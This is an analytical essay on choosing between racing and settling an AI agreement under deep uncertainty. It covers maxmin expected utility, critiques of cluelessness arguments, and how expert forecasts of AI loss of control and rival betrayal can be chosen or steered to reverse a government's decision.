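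Two more axioms connect these rankings. Consistency requires the final choice to respect any proof that one option is at least as good as another. Caution, introduced earlier, requires the final choice to rank a sure thing at least as high as an uncertain option whenever people can't prove that the uncertain option is at least as good. The theorem shows that all these conditions hold exactly when the provable ranking follows the unanimity rule and the final choice follows maxmin expected utility, with the same set of priors and the same utilities.

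The case for the pessimistic rule depends mainly on caution. The divided advisers agree that settling is worth 76.5 but value racing at either 80 or 70. Without caution, the government could respect everything the advisers can prove and still base its choice on a smaller set of priors. If that set ran only from 0.20 to 0.22 for m, racing would score 78 and beat settling. Another government could keep the full set and settle, and neither could prove the other wrong.

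With caution, the government settles. The rival might betray the agreement, so settling isn't a sure thing, but the advisers agree that it is worth as much as a guaranteed 76.5. They can't prove that racing is worth at least that much, so settling counts as the better choice.

The axiom doesn't determine which option to prefer when both have disputed values. With the ranges in the table, neither pausing nor continuing is equivalent to a sure thing, so caution in the axiom's sense favors neither. Someone who calls a pause "the cautious option" is using the word in a different sense.

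Maxmin expected utility still ranks the two options, because the other axioms let us compare them indirectly, through guaranteed amounts. Racing is provably at least as good as a guaranteed 60, but not provably as good as any larger guaranteed amount. Under Caution, every larger amount is therefore at least as good as racing, so racing is worth exactly 60. By the same reasoning, settling is worth 45, so racing ranks higher.

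A government may find this indirect comparison unconvincing. Nobody has offered it a guaranteed 60 or 45, and an adviser who favors a pause can point to priors under which a pause is better. The theorem shows that the government won't contradict itself if it follows the rule, but this won't persuade anyone who rejects caution.

*Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2016) shows that a weaker version of caution permits less extreme rules. One such rule adds points to an option's expected utility under priors that the chooser finds less plausible, so those priors have less influence on the option's lowest score. For the government with the divided advisers, suppose the rule adds 8 points under the pessimistic prior. Racing's lowest score then rises from 70 to 78, which beats settling's 76.5, so the government races. If the rule adds only 5 points, racing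 scores 75 and the government settles. Both versions are consistent with everything the advisers can prove, and evidence about AI can't determine how cautious the government should be.

### Best guesses, ignorance and degrees

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, published essay competition entries critiquing DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition drew 76 entries and that the judges had not significantly changed their minds. The judges' response isn't strong evidence that the argument withstood the critiques. According to *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, the judges were DiGiovanni, Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, and DiGiovanni's post on best guesses draws heavily on his earlier work with Clifton.

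Some of the essays listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) defend acting on a best guess or ignoring unawareness. Defenders of best guesses start from the fact that people never know all the possible consequences of their actions. For example, people eat sandwiches without having listed every way a sandwich could kill them. DiGiovanni replies that people understand sandwiches well and have eaten plenty of them safely. His critics answer that this is only a difference of degree, since weak evidence about the far future is still evidence.

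They may be right about that, but a difference of degree can still matter. In the running example, the choice can depend on whether m is 0.20 or 0.24, a finer distinction than the evidence allows. DiGiovanni argues that the number people produce when forced to need not be what they really believe, and he sees no reason why a guess should override other considerations, such as moral duties.

One argument for ignoring unawareness relies on an analogy with a bet on the last of 100 balls, when the first 99 have all been red. A gambler who began by treating every possible sequence of colors as equally likely must still give the last ball an even chance of being red, while one who began by favoring simple patterns can be almost sure that it is red. On this argument, the second starting point is better, partly because it lets people learn from experience. People could similarly assume that their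 choices rarely have enormous effects, and disregard speculative arguments that they do.

Ignoring enormous effects of uncertain probability may be sensible for someone choosing a charity, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to pause AI, because those effects are the reason for considering a pause. A government that ignored them would leave out loss of control and betrayal, and would weigh little besides the ordinary benefits and drawbacks of AI.

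A commenter on DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, *Cluelessness*, argued more briefly that people may as well carry on with their plans, because if DiGiovanni is right, nobody can tell what they should do, and if he is wrong, they should do what they were already planning. Another commenter answered that people could still carry on, but no longer for the right reasons. The first commenter also assumes that people have no other reasons to guide them. A government that couldn't compare the total consequences of pausing and continuing might still have a duty not to impose a deadly risk on people who never agreed to it.

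In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts sets of priors but shows that they rule out more than DiGiovanni thought. Suppose the government with the divided advisers could also choose a compromise worth 77 to the optimists and 71 to the pessimists. The unanimity rule can't rank the compromise against racing or against settling. But a fair coin toss between racing and settling is worth 78.25 to the optimists and 73.25 to the pessimists, so both should prefer it to the compromise. The government can therefore reject the compromise, though it still has to choose between racing and settling.

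Thornley suggests choosing an option that is best under at least one prior. In *Results*, one judge calls this very thin support. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one prior but terrible under another that favors leaving to campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' expected utility ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the ranges in the table, the midpoints are 77.5 for racing and 63 for settling, and the half-widths are 17.5 and 18, so racing is better to degree 14.5/35.5, or about 0.41. Adding the small benefit of the trade deal lowers this only slightly, to 0.38.

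However, the formula can fail to reflect agreement. Of the two advisers who expected either a calm or a tense decade, one valued racing at 80 and settling at 85.5, and the other valued them at 60 and 63. Both prefer settling, but under the formula it is better only to degree 0.2 because the two options' ranges are treated separately. One judge suggested using the midpoint of the differences between the options instead, which would reflect the advisers' agreement but can produce preferences that form a cycle.

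The same judge worried mainly that the set's boundaries are too vague to support even a verdict of degree. If the top of b's range were 0.30 instead of 0.50, Vinding's formula would favor racing to degree 0.21 instead of 0.41.

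## Forecasts of AI catastrophe: who sets the range and how it can be steered

A government would most likely ask experts where the ranges for loss of control (m) and betrayal (b) should end. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are easy to find, but they run from almost 0% to almost 100%, and few address the question a government would be asking. Forecasts of betrayal are much scarcer.

### What forecasters expect from AI

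Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. They ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, similar questions in the survey also had medians of 5%, except one with a median of 10%. As of October 2025, the results of a 2024 follow-up were still forthcoming.

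A government could get almost any value of m it liked from those answers.

| Value taken from the survey | m | Expected utility of racing | Settling is better if b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.05 | 95 | never better |
| Mean | 0.162 | 83.8 | 7% |
| Top of the middle 90% | 0.70 | 30 | 67% |
| Highest answer | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

More recent forecasting exercises use different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. At m = 0.10, racing is worth 90, and settling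 can't beat that even if the rival is perfectly honest. But the question leaves out AI takeovers that don't kill many people, which would still be loss of control.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's anonymous answers and revise their own. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, and a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would. The median forecast for 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was only 1%, even with rapid progress. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition, because Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as catastrophic. A cyberattack that did $100 billion in damage would meet that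 definition, but it would not deserve the same score of 0 as extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to their scale could move some risks above or below 10%.

Their figure of 21.5% has a confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the survey measured the average answer, not how far apart the experts were, so an official would be wrong to use it as the range for m.

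The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question as the 2023 survey to an audience at Harvard, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend. In an earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked through their differences. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey that approached over 4,000 researchers and found that most were not concerned about an existential threat. That result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, since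 someone could be unconcerned and still put the probability at 5%.

Citing individual experts allows even more freedom in choosing a figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its proposal with estimates of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10% to 25% from Amodei. An opponent could cite Yann LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which also lists Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9%. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others don't, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out.

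Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. If the government uses 15.8% as the top of m's range, racing scores 84.2, compared with 30 if it uses the researchers' 70%. The models' agreement is weak evidence, though. Kauk thinks they probably repeat what people have written, including the surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone could also shift the answer slightly by choosing models by price, since a typical cheap model gave about 7% and a typical expensive one about 13%.

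Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure m, the chance of losing control if this particular state races, because the question covers AI catastrophe on whatever path the world takes. Suppose a researcher thinks that governments have an even chance of slowing AI down, and that slowing down would remove the danger. If her m is 20%, she should answer 10%. The institute's questions about slow and rapid progress come closer to what a government needs, although AI could also progress rapidly without a race between states.

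### Who forecasts betrayal?

The forecasts most relevant to betrayal mostly concern whether there will be an agreement to break. *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page on the public forecasting site Metaculus, gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2035. A low chance of a treaty doesn't imply a high chance of cheating. If only states that mean to comply sign, b could be low for the same reason treaties are rare.

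Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, collected 362 responses from foreign policy experts between April and June 2026. More than 80% expected the world's AI rules to be fragmented in 2035, and respondents most often chose a deal between the United States and China as the likely route to a binding agreement. The survey had no question on whether either country would keep to such a deal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) comes closer to that question. In it, professional forecasters judged whether confidence-building measures between the two countries would succeed as AI enters the command of nuclear weapons, though such measures can fail even if neither country cheats.

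Supporters of a moratorium haven't filled the gap either. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI that is based on Roussel and colleagues' model, concedes that problems of trust and verification might prevent a mutual pause, but doesn't estimate their probability.

This imbalance can determine the decision before anyone argues about AI. Suppose a government takes 70% as the top of m's range from the survey of researchers and, having no forecasts of betrayal, admits every value of b. At worst, racing scores 30 and settling scores 0. The government races, even though racing may be 70% likely to end in disaster, because it has no forecasts to limit the risk of settling. If an official instead uses a single guess of 15% for b, settling scores 76.5 and wins, although the evidence is the same.

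Under the first convention, an adviser who wants to race has a good reason not to commission any research on whether rivals keep agreements, and under the second, an adviser who wants to settle does.

### One pessimist is enough

When experts disagree, maxmin expected utility follows the most pessimistic expert on each danger. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the rule this way with the example of epidemiologists advising a prime minister on a lockdown. They also note that the unanimity rule gives every expert a veto.

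In the earlier case, the highest admitted values are m = 0.40 for loss of control and b = 0.30 for betrayal, and settling wins by 63 to 60. Suppose an adviser who wants to race finds an expert who puts the probability of betrayal at 0.50. Settling drops to 45 and racing wins. If an adviser on the other side then finds an expert who puts loss of control at 0.60, racing drops to 40 and settling is ahead again. To reverse the result once more, the first adviser would need an expert who puts betrayal above about 0.56.

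The advisers can shift the range by choosing whom to invite, without lying or refuting anybody, and in the autumn of 2026 suitable witnesses would have been easy to find. *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, a Chinese news report by 高, describes testimony to New York's city council in which Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, put the chance of losing control on the present path at over 50%. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. If the top of m's range had been 0.40, Turner's testimony would not have changed it, but Coxon's would have raised it above 0.50 and lowered racing's score from 60 to below 50.

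Statements like these are also an awkward source for an upper limit, because "over 50%" doesn't include one. Neither does the "more than 10%" estimate in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

If the two sides keep raising their estimates of the risk, both options' scores approach 0 and the government faces the same tie as it would under total ignorance. Until then, the decision goes to whichever side gave the latest estimate. Optimists have no influence, because only the top of each range counts. The only way to lower the top is to exclude the pessimist who set it, so people end up arguing about who counts as an expert instead of about AI.

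The unanimity rule is harder to abuse in one respect, because adding a prior can break agreement but can never turn a verdict for racing into a verdict for settling. However, if the government follows Bewley and keeps to its present course when it can't compare the options, one prior that breaks agreement is enough to protect that course, and people who favor the present course will look for such a prior.

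### Five experts, and then a hundred

People can steer other decision rules as well as worst-case ones. Suppose five experts put the probability of loss of control at 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and the probability of betrayal at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.50. The government can apply maxmin expected utility to all of the estimates, or first drop the highest one for each danger. It can also replace the set with a single prior built from the averages or the medians.

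| Method | Racing | Settling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all estimates | 60 | 45 | Race |
| Worst case without the highest of each | 70 | 72 | Settle |
| Averages (m = 0.21, b = 0.20) | 79 | 72 | Race |
| Medians (m = 0.20, b = 0.15) | 80 | 76.5 | Race |

Dropping the outliers makes the government more willing to settle here, because the pessimist about betrayal was so far from everyone else.

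Suppose one expert is willing to exaggerate. Under the plain worst-case rule, the expert at m = 0.40 can switch the choice to settling by claiming anything above 0.55. Under averaging, the same expert has to claim more than 0.75. With medians, the middle expert only needs to move from 0.20 to 0.24. After trimming, the expert who put betrayal at 0.20 can switch the choice back to racing by claiming 0.23. On this panel, the plain worst-case rule is far from the easiest to manipulate, because its two scores happen to be 15 points apart while the trimmed scores are almost level.

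The difference between the rules is clearer in a larger panel. Suppose there are 100 experts, with twenty giving each of the five estimates for each danger, so that all the scores stay the same. Suppose also that anyone who exaggerates changes only one of their two estimates. Reversing the choice then takes eight people under averaging and ten under medians, but only one under the plain worst-case rule, however large the panel.

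Trimming is a weaker fix than it seems. If the government drops the twenty highest estimates for each danger, it removes all the 0.50s for betrayal. But if one more expert moves from 0.05 to 0.50, there are twenty-one, so one remains after trimming and settling falls from 72 to 45. When estimates cluster, an expert near the cutoff can change the result as much as the most extreme expert could before trimming.

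An organizer can shift an average or median by packing the panel, a weakness the worst-case rule lacks. Adding fifty people who agree that m is 0.40 would raise the average to about 0.27 and the median to 0.30, but it wouldn't change the worst case, because someone on the panel already held that view. A government that filled its panel from the Harvard audience would get a very different average from one that surveyed conference authors.

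A single-prior method still requires a choice of how to summarize the forecasts. At b = 0.05, settling is worth 85.5. Racing is worth 95 if the official uses the median of the 2023 survey, but 83.8 if the official uses the mean. The median therefore favors racing and the mean favors settling, so an official can reverse the decision without changing a single answer. This kind of steering is hard to notice partly because nobody would call an official a fanatic for preferring means to medians.

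The wording of a question gives even more room to steer a forecast. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. For an event that kills over a tenth of humanity by then, the chance was 5% if progress is rapid. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the size of the framing effect in a survey of the public had surprised the organizers. The employee thought that experts, most of whom already had settled views, were less susceptible. Forecasts can also be misreported by honest mistake. The discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that it had to correct a result from its expert panel, which it had first presented as a plain probability even though the question had involved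 predicting other people's judgments.

Forecasters may also adjust their estimates to influence policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey doesn't show that any of them adjusted their estimates, but people who prefer a particular policy have a reason to. One exaggerated estimate can affect the decision far more under a rule that acts on the highest estimate than under a rule that averages thousands of estimates.

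### Combining experts' opinions

Economists have studied which sets of priors a group may reasonably use. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) considers a society that follows maxmin expected utility and whose members each have their own utilities and a single prior. If society meets two conditions that require it to respect certain kinds of agreement among its members, its utility must be a weighted average of their utilities, and its set of priors may contain only weighted averages of their priors.

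For the panel of five, this stops an official from adding m = 0.60 on a hunch, because no average of numbers up to 0.40 can reach 0.60. The official could still find a sixth expert who believes it. The government also keeps a great deal of choice, because it may use a single average of all the priors, which gave 79 to 72, or the full collection, which gave 60 to 45. Society can add a requirement, which the paper also considers, that it may not rule out anybody's belief, but then every extremist's belief stays in the set.

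Richard Woodward and Richard Bishop's "How to Decide When Experts Disagree" (1997) is about policymakers who have no basis for saying which expert is more likely to be right. It treats this as complete ignorance and applies Arrow and Hurwicz's result that only an option's best and worst outcomes then matter. With the five experts, racing is worth between 60 and 95 and settling between 45 and 85.5. Racing has both a better best outcome and a better worst outcome, so it wins however pessimistic the government is. Without the highest estimate of each danger, the ranges become 70 to 95 for racing and 72 to 85.5 for settling, and settling wins only if the government gives the worst outcome more than about 83% of the weight.

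Their approach explains why the number of experts who hold a view doesn't matter. If nobody can weigh one expert against another, ten experts who agree count the same as one. That seems right if all ten learned their view from the same paper, but wrong if they reached it independently. Most governments will know something about how the experts reached their view, so they aren't completely ignorant about the experts and the argument no longer applies.

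A set can also grow for technical reasons. In an example from Bastianello and colleagues, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with between 15 and 45 of them blue. One bet pays on red or green, and its chance of winning could be as low as 1/2. The other pays on blue or green, so its chance is 2/3 whatever the mix, and maxmin expected utility picks it. But the group's preference can change if it first learns whether the drawn ball is green. If it is, both bets pay. If it isn't, the first bet pays on red, whose chance is now at least 2/5, and the second pays on blue, whose chance could be as low as 1/3, so the group would rather have the first bet. The group therefore picks the second bet before learning the color, even though it knows that nothing it could learn would make it prefer that bet.

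Bastianello and colleagues remove the conflict by adding priors. Each new prior combines one expert's probability for green with other experts' probabilities for red and blue if green is ruled out. With the larger set, the first bet still scores 1/2, the second falls to 4/9, and the group picks the first bet from the start.

The repair makes the group consistent over time, but the prior that brings the second bet down to 4/9 describes an urn with 50 red balls, and everybody knows there are 30. That prior also violates the condition about weighted averages, since experts who all give red a probability of 1/3 can't average 5/9. A government that expected news about its rival before it acted could enlarge its set of priors in the same way to stay consistent over time, and reverse its decision without any new evidence about AI or the rival.

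### Safeguards and how to get around them

A government could admit an estimate only if enough experts hold it, say one in twenty. This is roughly Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic, applied to estimates instead of outcomes. It would prevent a single expert from setting the range, but an organized group could still do so by getting enough of its members invited to reach the threshold. In the 2023 survey, a threshold of one in twenty leaves the top of m at about 70%, still high enough to favor settling unless the highest admitted b is above two thirds.

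Track record seems a fairer basis than opinion for excluding forecasters, but so far it gives a government little reason to drop either superforecasters or domain experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that were asked in a 2022 tournament and had resolved by mid-2025, and they performed about equally well overall. Even if one group had clearly done better, accuracy on questions about the next three years might not carry over to forecasts about superintelligence.

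Hansen and Sargent would use data to set the limit, keeping only the priors that are hard to distinguish from the baseline on the available evidence. This might work for betrayal if there have been enough similar agreements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals secretly broke 3 of 20 comparable treaties. If the government excludes any value of b that would make three or fewer breaches less than 5% likely, the top of the range is about 0.34 and settling scores 59. With a 10% cutoff, the top is about 0.30 and settling scores nearly 63. Racing at m = 0.40 scores 60, so racing wins at the 5% level and settling wins at the 10% level, though both levels are conventional.

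The choice of comparable treaties has just as much effect. If an adviser broadens the list to 40 treaties with 6 breaches, the rate of cheating stays the same but there is twice as much data. The top of the range then drops to about 0.275, even at the 5% level, and settling scores 65. No one can tell from the data whether a fishing agreement belongs on a list of precedents for an AI settlement.

Hill proposes ranking sets of priors by confidence. The chooser starts with a small set that reflects her best judgment and surrounds it with larger sets, in which she has more confidence because they exclude fewer priors. The higher the stakes, the larger the set she must use. For the panel of five, the smallest set might contain only the medians, the next might reach 0.30 for m and 0.20 for b, and the largest would cover all five members' forecasts. The government would race if the stakes were low,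 settle if they were moderate, and race if they were high.

This makes advisers say how seriously they take an estimate, not just whether to include it, as with a plain set. That is an improvement for ordinary policy. But the choice between racing and settling clearly has high stakes, so under this rule the government would use the largest set, the one a single extremist can shift.

Fixing the set before anyone knew the options would help, because advisers couldn't tell which estimates would favor their side, but it's rather late for that with AI. A government could still have one panel set the range for m and another set the range for b, keep the panels apart, and reveal both ranges at the same time. That would stop advisers from raising one estimate in response to the other, such as answering a b of 0.50 with an m of 0.60. They could still exaggerate, because a partisan knows which way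 to push without seeing the other panel's range. A higher m never helps racing, and a higher b never helps settling.

Using the same set for other decisions gives partisans a reason not to skew it. An adviser who inflates b to discourage a settlement also weakens the case for any other agreement that relies on the rival's honesty, including ones the adviser may want. This won't deter an adviser who cares only about the race.

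The most obvious safeguard is to hold both dangers to the same standard of evidence, but the choice of standard decides in advance whether the government races or settles. If the standard is published forecasts, there are a great many for loss of control and hardly any for betrayal, so the range for b stays wide open and the government races. If the standard is a historical record, only betrayal has one, so the range for m stays wide open and the government settles.

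The easiest improvement would be to commission the missing forecasts. A government could ask arms control specialists how likely the rival is to cheat successfully within ten years of signing a particular settlement, and ask AI researchers how likely the state is to lose control within ten years if it races. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks similar conditional questions about AI progress. Both panels should be the same size, face the same admission threshold, and publish the full spread of their answers. Partisans would still argue about who belongs on each panel, but a government would no longer race or settle merely because only one danger had been studied.
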